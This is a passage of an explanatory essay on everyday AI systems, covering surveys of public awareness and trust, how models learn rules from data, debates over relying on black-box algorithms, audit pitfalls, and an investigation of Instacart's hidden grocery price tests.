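# Everyday AI, black-box systems and the limits of governing by trust

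## What everyday AI is, how much of it people notice, and what makes it a black box

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human judgement, such as sorting, predicting, recommending or answering questions. Everyday AI is AI that companies and public bodies build into ordinary products and services, whether or not people can tell it is there. Examples include ChatGPT, the program that moves emails to the junk folder, and the score a lender checks before approving a loan.

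Most of these systems are black boxes to nearly everyone they affect. An observer can see a black box's inputs and outputs but cannot see or follow how it gets from one to the other. Someone who wants to know whether such a system works, or whether it treats people fairly, can take the maker's word for it or look to someone independent to check. Much of the argument over governing everyday AI is about how far the maker's word can be trusted and what checking adds. Either way, it matters how many people know that there is a system to ask about.

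### The AI in an ordinary day

A woman opens her email before work. Overnight, a spam filter has compared each new message with patterns from millions of earlier ones and moved a few to a folder she rarely opens. Her navigation app predicts the traffic on each stretch of road and proposes a route. At lunch she scrolls through a social media feed, which a model has ordered by estimating which posts will hold her attention. She buys shoes from an online shop, where software may have set the price using data about demand and possibly about her. She looks up a sore knee, and the search engine puts an AI-written summary above the links. In the evening she asks a chatbot to help with a letter.

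She chose to use the chatbot, knew a machine would answer, and can close the window. The route is nearly as clear a case, since she can ignore it. She had less choice over the other systems. She picked the email provider but not its filter, and the social network but not its ranking. The search summary appeared without her asking for it. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults whether they ever read such summaries, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure. She did not choose the software behind the price at all, and the price looks like any other.

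Other systems never appear on her screen. An employer may use software to rank her job application, a bank may use a model to score her as a borrower, and a benefits office may use a program to decide whose claim to investigate. In these cases the user is the deployer, the organisation that applies the system to people, which has often bought it from a separate developer. A driver who gets a bad route finds out within the hour and can try another app, whereas a job applicant gets a single rejection and has nothing to compare it with.

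People know far less about some everyday uses of AI than about the famous ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that, of 3,513 UK residents surveyed, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% knew that AI plays a part in assessing welfare benefits. Most Britons have never ridden in a driverless car, while millions claim benefits, so awareness seems to depend more on news coverage than on contact with the technology.

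### How much of it people notice

The clearest measurement comes from a web survey of nearly 4,000 US adults by the polling company Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. It ran from 26 November to 4 December 2024. Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 50% said they had not and 14% were unsure. The survey also asked about voice assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. In the same week, 99% had used at least one of these six kinds of product and 83% had used at least four. Half of the people who said they had used no AI had used five or six.

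The awareness gap is the difference between those two answers, or how much more often people encounter AI than recognise it. In Gallup's headline figures, the gap is 63 percentage points.

How seriously to take the 63 figure depends on what counts as AI. Gallup defined it as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which is loose enough that it could cover the physics simulations forecasters have long used to predict rain. Few engineers would call those AI. Gallup also counted anyone who used a product with AI features, whether or not they encountered those features, so someone who visits a shopping site only to reorder the same item counts as an AI user. A sceptic could say that some respondents were right about their own use of AI and Gallup was wrong.

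That objection narrows the gap but does not close it. 83% of adults had used four or more of the six products, so at least that share would still count as users if any three were removed from the list. Voice assistants are the hardest product for a sceptic to exclude, because Siri and Alexa interpret spoken language and almost any definition of AI covers them. Half of all adults had used one that week, including 35% of those who said they had used no AI and 47% of the unsure. About 24% of all US adults had therefore used a voice assistant that week without reporting that they had used AI. Gallup's data put the gap at a quarter of the population on a cautious reading and nearly two-thirds on a generous one.

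The share of people who say they use AI also depends on which products the survey counts. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), a poll for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that 50% of Americans reported using an "AI service" in the past week. In its later monthly tracker, Epoch AI (2026) tells respondents that the term means consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, all of them generative AI, which produces text or images on request. That category is much narrower than Gallup's "AI-enabled product", yet a larger share of people said yes. More than a year of growth in chatbot use must explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that people can remember opening ChatGPT, but have to work out which of their apps count as "AI-enabled products". Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) used another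 definition in its survey of 30,698 adults. It counted 59% as users of generative AI over three months, excluding people who had used only voice assistants or robot vacuums, although 54% had used a voice assistant.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI. Asked for their impression of how often they interacted with AI, 36% said several times a day or more, and a third said less often than several times a week. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Search engines got 3%, and virtual assistants and social media 2% each. None of the categories Pew sorted the answers into covers prices, credit or public benefits.

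People can know about AI without recognizing it in everyday products. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports on a survey of 11,004 adults in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. In the survey, 85% said they had heard at least a little about AI, but only 30% correctly answered all six multiple-choice questions about which everyday product used it. The spam filter question was the hardest, with 51% answering correctly. Some of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, since each question offered four products and a "not sure" option.

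The same survey is a reason to be cautious about any figure for how often people interact with AI. Among people who got all six questions right, 44% thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. High scorers also had more education and spent more time online, so they may really have encountered more AI. But part of the difference is surely that they were better at recognizing it. The 36% from 2026 reflects both contact with AI and recognition of it, and the question cannot separate the two.

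AI experts think the public greatly underestimates how often people interact with AI. *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes two 2024 surveys in which 79% of AI experts believed that people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, compared with 27% of the public. The experts were also guessing, and they use these tools much more than most people do, but their guess is consistent with Gallup's product list.

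No survey since then appears to have repeated Gallup's test, which paired the question "have you used AI?" with a list of products. In *Americans Cool Toward AI*, a 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup asked people how knowledgeable they considered themselves about AI, and 70% said somewhat or extremely. Pew asked about doorbells, thermostats and vacuum cleaners in 2026, but explained that some models use AI, which gives the answer away. The nearest thing to a new test is Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults drawn from an online panel, not a random sample. In that survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average respondents judged only 48% of twelve statements about AI correctly. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but the average score was 49%. Someone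 could do badly on these statements and still recognise a recommendation engine as AI. Chatbots and search summaries have made some AI conspicuous since 2024, but it is unknown whether they have also made people better at noticing the rest.

### Using AI without trusting its makers

Few Americans trust companies to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 27% said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Pew's February survey used a different scale but found similar distrust. In that survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. Confidence in the government was even lower, with 67% having little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively and 5% having a great deal or quite a bit.

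Some of this distrust is partisan. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows that between 2024 and 2026, when the White House changed hands, the share of Republicans without confidence in government regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points. Majorities of both parties still lack confidence in companies as well as government.

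Meanwhile 49% of US adults use a chatbot, and nearly all of them use something on Gallup's list. That looks like a contradiction only if using a thing means trusting it. *Reliance* is acting on the expectation that a system will work. *Trust* is reliance on a person or institution without checking, in the belief that it is competent and means well. The driver who follows the proposed route relies on the app, and may think very little of the company that runs it. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers survey, put it this way: "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things." (Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system at all, as opposed to the people behind it.)

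*Trustworthiness*, the third concept, means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. People can also trust a company that cuts corners. Polls measure trust, but they provide almost no information about trustworthiness, because hardly any respondents have been in a position to check whether companies deserve it. A campaign that raised Gallup's 27% to 60% would not be an achievement if the companies behaved exactly as before, and it might do harm, since people who trust a company stop scrutinizing it.

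Even "reliance" poorly describes people's relationship to systems that organisations use on them. When a bank uses a credit model to assess an applicant, the bank relies on the model, but the applicant suffers the consequences when it is wrong. She also has little say in whether the bank uses it. In the 2024 survey by McClain and colleagues, 59% of US adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 55% wanted more control.

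### How a model learns a rule from data

Some everyday software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call these hand-coded systems and give the rule-based handling of public benefits as the standard example. For most of what is now called AI, the developer instead supplies examples, and a training program derives the rule from them.

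A simple spam filter shows how. The developer starts with a large set of emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam. For every word in the vocabulary the model has one adjustable number, called a weight. To judge an email, it adds up the weights of the words that occur in it and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

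Here $x_i$ is 1 if the email contains word $i$ and 0 if it does not, $w_i$ is the weight of that word, and $b$ is a starting value that applies to every email. Before training, all the weights are zero, so $p$ is 0.5 for every message and the filter is useless. Training consists of going through the marked emails and correcting each weight a little after each one:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y - p)\,x_i$$

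The value $y$ is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and $\eta$ is a small step size, say 0.1. If the first email is spam and contains the word "prize", the error $y - p$ is 0.5 and the weight of "prize" goes up by 0.05. The starting value $b$ is corrected in the same way. After many thousands of corrections, the weights stop changing much.

Suppose the weights settle at 2.0 for "prize", 1.2 for "free" and −1.5 for "meeting", with $b$ at −1. An email that contains "prize" and "free" but no other weighted words scores 2.2, which gives a spam probability of 0.90. Adding the word "meeting" lowers the score to 0.7 and the probability to 0.67. If the provider sends every email with a probability above 0.8 to the junk folder, the second version reaches the inbox.

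The spam filter's rule that "meeting" suggests a legitimate email came from the data. Nobody chose it, and other people's email would have produced a different rule. This is fairly harmless with spam, but when the examples are a firm's past hiring decisions, the same procedure reproduces whatever habits the past recruiters had, and no line of code states them.

Anyone with the list of weights can see why this filter sent an email to junk. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish such "glass-box" systems from "black-box" ones. They list two further types: general-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, and agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps by themselves. The usual black-box design is the neural network, which stacks sums like the one above in layers, so that the results of one layer become the inputs of the next. A large network has billions of weights,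 and a single weight no longer stands for a word or for anything else a person could name.

### Three sources of opacity

People call a system a black box for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Jenna Burrell set out three of these reasons in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), a paper that writers on the subject still use as their starting point.

One reason a system can be a black box is that the company knows what data and model it uses but keeps them secret, to protect a trade secret, to stop people from gaming the system, or to avoid awkward questions. The risk of gaming is real. In the spam example, a spammer who could read the weights would write "meeting" into every message. But a firm that prefers not to be examined can make the same argument, and an outsider cannot tell whether gaming is its real concern.

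Another is lack of technical knowledge. Most people do not have the specialist skill to read code or a table of weights. Even if the bank published its credit model, the rejected applicant could not understand it without help.

The last kind of opacity comes from the scale and complexity of the model itself. Burrell examined a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how they tell an 8 from a 3 would mention closed loops. The network's inner units matched no such features, and inspecting them did not reveal a reason anyone could follow. This kind of opacity would remain even with full access and full expertise, and it affects the developer's own engineers as well as the public. Burrell's network was tiny compared with the models that now write search summaries.

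Secrecy is the only one of the three causes that a company could end by choice. It could publish what it knows, or show it in confidence to an inspector if publication would help spammers. A deployer that bought its system may first have to get the information from the developer, but the two firms have it between them. A company can only ease the public's lack of technical knowledge, by describing its system plainly. The rest takes education, or experts who read on the public's behalf, such as auditors and journalists. Publishing information doesn't remove complexity, but a company can decide before building a system to use a simpler model. That may be reasonable for a credit score, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. It isn't possible for a chatbot, because no model with a readable list of weights can hold a conversation.

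Complexity gets most of the attention, and it makes a convenient excuse. A firm that answers a question about its pricing with "the algorithm is very complicated" may be telling the truth and still be choosing to withhold simple facts, such as which customer data the model uses, what target the firm set for it, and how often its results are wrong. The ordinary definition of a black box also assumes an observer who sees inputs and outputs, but many people inside these systems see less than that. A shopper, for example, sees only the price she is offered.

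### Transparency, oversight and the oversight gap

*Transparency* is making information about a system available to users, the people affected, regulators or the public. *Oversight* is checking by someone with the authority to demand information and require changes. Each can exist without the other. A company can publish a long technical document that no one with that authority reads, and an inspector can examine a system under a confidentiality agreement and order changes without the public learning anything.

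Even when a rule is fully transparent, reading it may not reveal its important effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses a benefit to anyone whose record shows more than six months of continuous unemployment. Anyone can read this one-line rule, but it may still discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave if the records count the leave as unemployment. To find out, someone needs a reason to check and access to the records, so they can run the rule on real cases and compare the results for men and women.

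The public wants both transparency about AI and oversight of it. In the British government's survey, 78% agreed that legislation was needed to improve transparency about how AI systems are developed. In the Rutgers survey, 76% of Americans said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Some laws already require companies to label AI, which addresses the awareness gap. Support for oversight is at least as high. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 88% of UK residents said it was important that the government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

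The oversight gap is the difference between how widely AI is used and how far anyone independent of its maker checks it. It is harder to measure than the awareness gap because pollsters can ask people what they used last week, but they cannot estimate the amount of independent checking by surveying the public, and companies have no general duty to count it. The two gaps reinforce each other, because much oversight starts with a complaint, and people do not complain about a system they have never noticed. Yet closing the awareness gap would not close the oversight gap. Every claimant in Britain could learn that software helps to assess benefits without anyone outside the department ever having tested it.

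## The argument over relying on systems nobody can inspect

An outsider allowed to test that benefits software might find a model so complicated that nobody, including its developer, could follow how it reached a result. She could still measure how often it was right. Philosophers, computer scientists and doctors disagree about whether that is enough to justify relying on such a model. Most of their debate has been about medical software, where errors can kill patients.

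Both sides often confuse understanding a system with testing it, but an engineer can understand every line of a program that nobody has tested on real cases.

### The case for relying on what works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and why it helps is still uncertain. Few people think those patients should have gone without the drugs. Defenders of black-box medical software apply the same reasoning to it. They argue that if careful trials show that a program finds more tumours than a radiologist does, a hospital should use it, whether or not anyone can say what it picks up in the scan.

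They add that explanations have a poor record in medicine. For many years surgeons removed as much breast tissue as they could from cancer patients, because a theory of the disease implied this would stop it coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates. A doctor's own judgement is fairly opaque too, since the reasons she gives afterwards may not be what led to her decision. And if readable models are less accurate, using them means more missed diagnoses.

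A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die is a difficult case for this view. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated people with asthma as safer than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of black boxes reply that the forecast was right, given the care asthmatics normally got, and would mislead only a hospital that used it to decide who needed a bed. They propose approving each program for one specific task and testing it on that task. That rule is sensible, but a test on past patients would still have made the network look good, because asthmatics in those records really did survive more often. Someone had to notice the odd pattern before anyone could ask what caused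 it, and that is easier with a model people can read.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the intuition about aspirin into a general theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a program's result if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, without needing to know how it calculated the dose.

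The theory then needs some way to show that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which means comparing the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects the core of the model or some simplification in it
- the record of past successes and failures
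- the judgement of experts

They also argue against trying to open the black box. The usual method is to use a second program that produces a heat map or a set of simple rules meant to represent what the first one does. But the user has no more reason to believe the second program than the first, since it may have left out a variable that mattered. A third program could be used to check the second, but then the third would need checking too.

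Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability settles what to do. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would start antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first, and the prediction does not determine which group is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. One reason is that a person can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.

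The arguments above concern experts who use a program, but *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) is about the general public. Knowles and Richards argue that members of the public mostly do not use AI but are "subject to AI", often without noticing, and that they cannot assess one system, let alone the hundreds they meet. People already rely on other complicated institutions without assessing them. A patient, for example, does not examine a surgeon's training, but sees the white coat and assumes that someone checks who gets to wear one. Knowles and Richards think public trust in AI could work in the same way if expert auditors examined each system's documentation and had the power to act on what they found, and if the public saw regulators catching and removing bad systems.

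They even suggest that explaining a model's inner workings to the public would reduce trust, because it would give people the impression that they have to judge each system for themselves. They offer no experiment to support this. Their argument also doesn't justify relaxing now, because they wrote that the public had good reason to distrust AI as long as nobody enforced rules on it. Pew's figures showed that few US adults are confident the government will enforce them effectively.

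### The case against

In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) argues that trusting someone means expecting them both to be reliable and to act on one's behalf. His example is a broker who knows her client is committed to fighting climate change but invests his money in coal and earns him a good return. She has done her job competently, but the client may still feel betrayed. To judge whether someone will act on their behalf, people need some insight into how and why that person does the job. They cannot get that insight into a deep neural network, so von Eschenbach concludes that such a system may be reliable but that trusting it is not fitting.

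The broker example supports a weaker conclusion than that. The client can find out about the coal by seeing what the broker bought, without following her reasoning. Similarly, a bank could publish which data its credit model uses and whom it turns down, even if nobody can read the model's weights. Von Eschenbach comes close to this position. He thinks techniques for explaining how black-box systems work are promising but limited, and that it would be more fruitful to make the whole arrangement of people and institutions around a system trustworthy. He also objects to secret algorithms because the people they harm often have no way to dispute the result.

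Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can trust software at all. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the philosophical literature and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify with goodwill, commitment or moral responsibility. On most accounts, software has none of these. A driver may be annoyed when a car won't start, but it would be odd to hold the car morally responsible. Some philosophers therefore say that trust in AI can only mean trust in the people who design it. Others worry that calling the software itself trustworthy helps those people escape responsibility when it fails. Neither point is an argument against relying on software, but both are reasons to examine the firm behind it.

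Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes the medical argument's assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors. US courts have used it in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

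A simple model leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-entry form, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, and a mistake can decide whether someone gets bail. Anyone can also work out their own result from the three rules, or object that a court should not hold a man's age and sex against him. That objection is harder to argue with COMPAS, because its formula is a trade secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be quite readable if its maker published it.

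A central factual question in the dispute is how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that fit in a table, such as ages, incomes and past offences. Credit scores and many benefits checks use this kind of data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods she compared differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data and improve the predictions. The case is harder to make for images, though she thinks researchers can build some readability into those models too.

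Cynthia Rudin proposed two rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule looks easier to defend, because it would let people compare accuracy for each system instead of arguing about trade-offs in general.

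Rudin, like Durán and Jongsma, distrusts explanations that a second program adds afterwards. If the second program agrees with the first 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and even when the two agree, they may have used different factors. But the argument about using one program to justify trust in another does not apply to her own proposal, because people can interpret three rules without a second program.

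### Trustworthiness before trust

Rudin also objects that companies profit from black boxes without necessarily answering for individual errors. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing mistake in a complicated score, while the firm that sold the score loses nothing. This objection is about the firm's incentive to be careful, so it would apply even if the model were perfectly readable.

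In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that public debate focuses far too much on how much people trust institutions and too little on whether the institutions deserve it. She was discussing accountants, schools and hospitals, not AI, but the problem is similar. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and lost them, and some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. Other people's trust is poor evidence as well. To the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, O'Neill answers that "they jolly well can". The number of people who use a chatbot is also poor evidence that it deserves trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she describes her aim as "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

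Placing trust intelligently takes evidence, which is hard to get because the untrustworthy have to hide what they are. Audits can provide some of it indirectly. According to O'Neill, a good audit gives managers a reason to behave well and helps outsiders decide whom to trust. Many audits do neither. Staff learn to satisfy the checklist, "watching the boxes and not the patient", or auditors publish findings that only other auditors can follow. O'Neill observes that public trust fell during two or three decades of increasing accountability. That is a reason to doubt that requiring an audit is enough, though it doesn't show that audits caused the fall.

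It also matters who defines trustworthiness, because a company that writes its own definition will probably meet it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that trustworthiness was a contested concept, "shaped by those with the power to define it".

### How far the medicine analogy goes

The comparison with aspirin and lithium is the best argument for relying on black boxes. Before a modern drug goes on sale, the company tests it on people, normally comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States or the European Medicines Agency, then examines the evidence and can refuse approval. Approval is for stated conditions and doses. Once the drug is on sale, doctors report side effects, and the regulator can add a warning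 or withdraw the drug.

In the years before 2016, roughly nine in ten drugs that entered development never won approval for any use, and about half of those that reached the last stage of trials failed there. Each had a maker that thought it worth testing, and many came with a plausible theory of why they would work. If doctors had relied on the makers' word, patients would be taking these drugs now. The history of medicine shows that explanations and makers' confidence are both poor substitutes for a test.

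Everyday AI often skips these steps. In most places a shop can switch on new pricing software without showing anyone a trial. Even where somebody has run a good trial, software differs from a pill in ways that weaken the result:

- A pill is the same chemical next year, but a developer can update a model overnight. A model can also stay the same while its surroundings change. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which showed the type of machine and not the state of the patient. Such a model may fail when a hospital buys new equipment.
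- Results may not carry over from one place to another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments and was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.
- Patient and doctor both want the patient to get better. A shop and its customer do not want the same price, so pricing software can work exactly as intended and leave the customer worse off.
- A patient who gets worse usually goes back to the doctor. A bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so its records contain almost no trace of one whole kind of mistake.

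The analogy therefore justifies relying on a program that nobody can explain only if somebody has tested it against the alternatives and keeps watching it. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, makes a related distinction, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

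### What a good average hides

Checking can also go wrong, even when the checker is honest and the arithmetic is right. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to make 10,000 decisions, and an auditor finds that 2% of them are wrong, which may well be fewer than the staff got wrong before. But suppose that 1,000 of the claimants have their names spelled differently in two databases, and the program handles their cases badly.

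| Claimants | Decisions | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spelling | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Two spellings | 1,000 | 11% | 110 |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

A tenth of the claimants suffer 55% of the errors. Their risk of a wrong decision is 11%, compared with 1% for everyone else, so the overall error rate of 2% is accurate but doesn't match any claimant's actual risk.

An auditor who checks 500 decisions at random will not easily see this. About 50 of them will involve two spellings, and she can expect five or six errors among those, but by chance she might find only two. An error rate of 4% in so few cases would be easy to dismiss. If she drew all 500 from that group, she would expect 55 errors and could hardly miss the problem, but she would have to suspect the group first. A readable model can help her do that, because a rule that compares names letter by letter would make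 most people wonder about spelling.

Reported improvements can mislead in the same way. If an update halves the error rate for the larger group to 0.5% but raises it for the smaller one to 14%, total errors fall from 200 to 185, and the developer can truthfully say the system has become more accurate.

This is a problem for computational reliabilism as well as for auditors. The program gives correct results 98% of the time, so under that theory people are justified in believing it. Yet a claimant with two spellings who knew the figures would be foolish to rely on the 98%. Philosophers call this the generality problem. How reliable a process is depends on which class of cases one counts, and the theory does not specify the class. Durán and Pozzi raise two related worries. A system can remain reliable overall after a rare but disastrous mistake, such as telling a cancer patient that she is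 healthy. Researchers who have only a few indicators of reliability may also give them too much weight.

### Doubts about transparency, and some replies

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford are among the scholars who doubt that publishing more information is the remedy when people cannot follow a model and averages can mislead. In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón (2025) draw on Ananny and Crawford's 2018 work and that of other critics to argue that full transparency can overwhelm non-experts with data they cannot interpret, and can make a system look fair while deeper problems stay hidden. O'Neill made a similar point in *A Point of View*, a BBC column, arguing that many people will never find the published information, will find it obscure, or will not know whether to believe it.

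Herrera and Calderón propose a way to govern opacity that nobody can remove. Their framework, LoBOX, distinguishes accidental opacity, caused by poor design, missing documentation or institutional secrecy, from opacity intrinsic to a complex model. Under the framework, an organisation should first reduce the accidental kind, then limit what it uses the model for and use interpretability tools to estimate which inputs mattered. Finally, outside audits, human review and a right to challenge decisions should give people grounds to trust the system where they cannot understand it. If there are complaints or failures, the organisation returns to an earlier stage. Explanations vary by audience, so an engineer sees technical detail while a rejected claimant sees the reason for the decision and how to appeal.

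Much of this is sensible, and it answers the worry about burying people in data. That worry is a reason to give the claimant a short account and the inspector a full one. *A Point of View* is right that most people won't read what a company publishes, but one journalist or lawyer who reads it can be enough.

The proposal is weaker on who decides which opacity is intrinsic. The developer knows the most about this but also has the most to gain from the answer. As Rudin's example shows, a system may be opaque because a firm chose a complicated model or kept a simple one secret. The interpretability tools in the middle stage produce the after-the-fact explanations that both Rudin and the reliabilists distrust. The last stage assumes auditors with real access and authority, and many everyday systems have no such auditors. Herrera and Calderón call honest opacity "an institutional achievement",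 but a company that wants to avoid scrutiny could use that phrase to defend its opacity without setting up the institutions.

### Five questions to ask of any system

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nearly everyone on both sides wants someone competent to check the systems that matter, and they disagree mainly about how much explanation this requires. Their arguments lead to five questions. An explanation of the model may help answer several of them, but none is about whether anyone can explain it.

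1. *Do the people affected know it is there?* Patients generally know that they are taking a drug, and can connect it with what happens next. A job applicant ranked by hidden software cannot.

2. *Does anyone independent measure its results?* The maker's documents are not results, and neither is an overall average. The measurement should cover the groups most likely to do badly, against a standard that the maker did not write.

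3. *Is it still the system that they measured?* A test applies to one version, used for one purpose on one population. After an update, a new use or a move to another city, someone has to show that the old figures still hold.

4. *Can a harmed person get redress?* Redress means having someone review a decision, correct it or pay compensation for it. A 2% error rate is much easier to accept if the 200 people can get their decisions put right, and their complaints may reveal a group that the auditor had not thought of.

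5. *Does the maker lose something when it fails?* O'Neill's example in *A Point of View* is a shop that takes back unwanted goods with no questions asked. Customers can reasonably infer that the shop expects few returns, because it would have to pay for them. A developer that bears no cost when its system wrongs somebody gives the public no such evidence, however sincerely it promises to be careful. Where a deployer stands between the developer and the public, the question applies to both firms.

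## Instacart's grocery price tests, and the choice between a notice and a ban

In 2025, Instacart, an American app for ordering groceries from local stores, showed some shoppers a dozen eggs at $4.69 and others the same eggs at $3.99. Shoppers had no reason to suspect that others saw a different price. The app had handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024. Volunteers exposed the differences by shopping at the same time and comparing screens. They could not see why the prices differed, and the state laws written for such pricing depend largely on the reason.

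### How a price test works

In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, a firm whose software lets retailers experiment with prices. In the basic experiment, an A/B test, the software splits customers at random into groups, shows each group a different price for the same product, and counts how many buy it.

Suppose a box of cereal costs a store $3.00. Of 1,000 shoppers who see it at $4.00, 300 buy it and the store makes a $300 profit. Of another 1,000 who see it at $4.40, 280 buy it and the store makes $392. The store has learned that it can charge everyone $4.40. If only 200 people had bought the cereal at the higher price, the store would have made $280, less than it made at $4.00.

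Two other practices look similar from the outside. Dynamic pricing changes the price as conditions change, as when a ride-hailing app charges more at rush hour. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about a person to estimate what she will pay. In a random test, personal data does not affect the price, and shoppers are assigned different prices by chance without knowing it.

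Instacart complained that news coverage had confused the three, and said that tests help retailers see where to lower prices for all customers. But in its advertising it promised retailers 1% to 3% more sales and 2% to 5% more profit on each additional sale, which suggests that the tool did more than find prices to cut. Instacart also said in the advertising that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment."

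### Shopping together

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes an investigation that the economic think tank ran with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. In September 2025 they ran five tests, each on one Safeway or Target store. Volunteers took part in four of the tests by video call and in the other from a conference room about a mile from the store. In each test, everyone selected the same store, put the same 18 to 20 products in the cart, took screenshots and stopped before paying. The researchers received prices from 437 people and kept 193 submissions. Many of the others were missing items or showed the wrong package size or store.

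Because everyone shopped at the same time for the same goods, changes in demand could not explain the differences. Across the tests, 74% of products had more than one price, and some had five. Eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Among products with several prices, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. The totals for whole baskets varied less, by about 7% on average:

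| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington, DC | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Another Safeway, Washington, DC | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

Most shoppers fell into a handful of groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. In Saint Paul, seven groups covered nearly everyone. The software seems to have given each person one price list for the whole store, because if it had drawn each product's price separately, a few dozen people would have seen dozens of different combinations of prices. The lists with low totals still included some high prices, and one shopper with the lowest total had the highest price for peanut butter and carrots.

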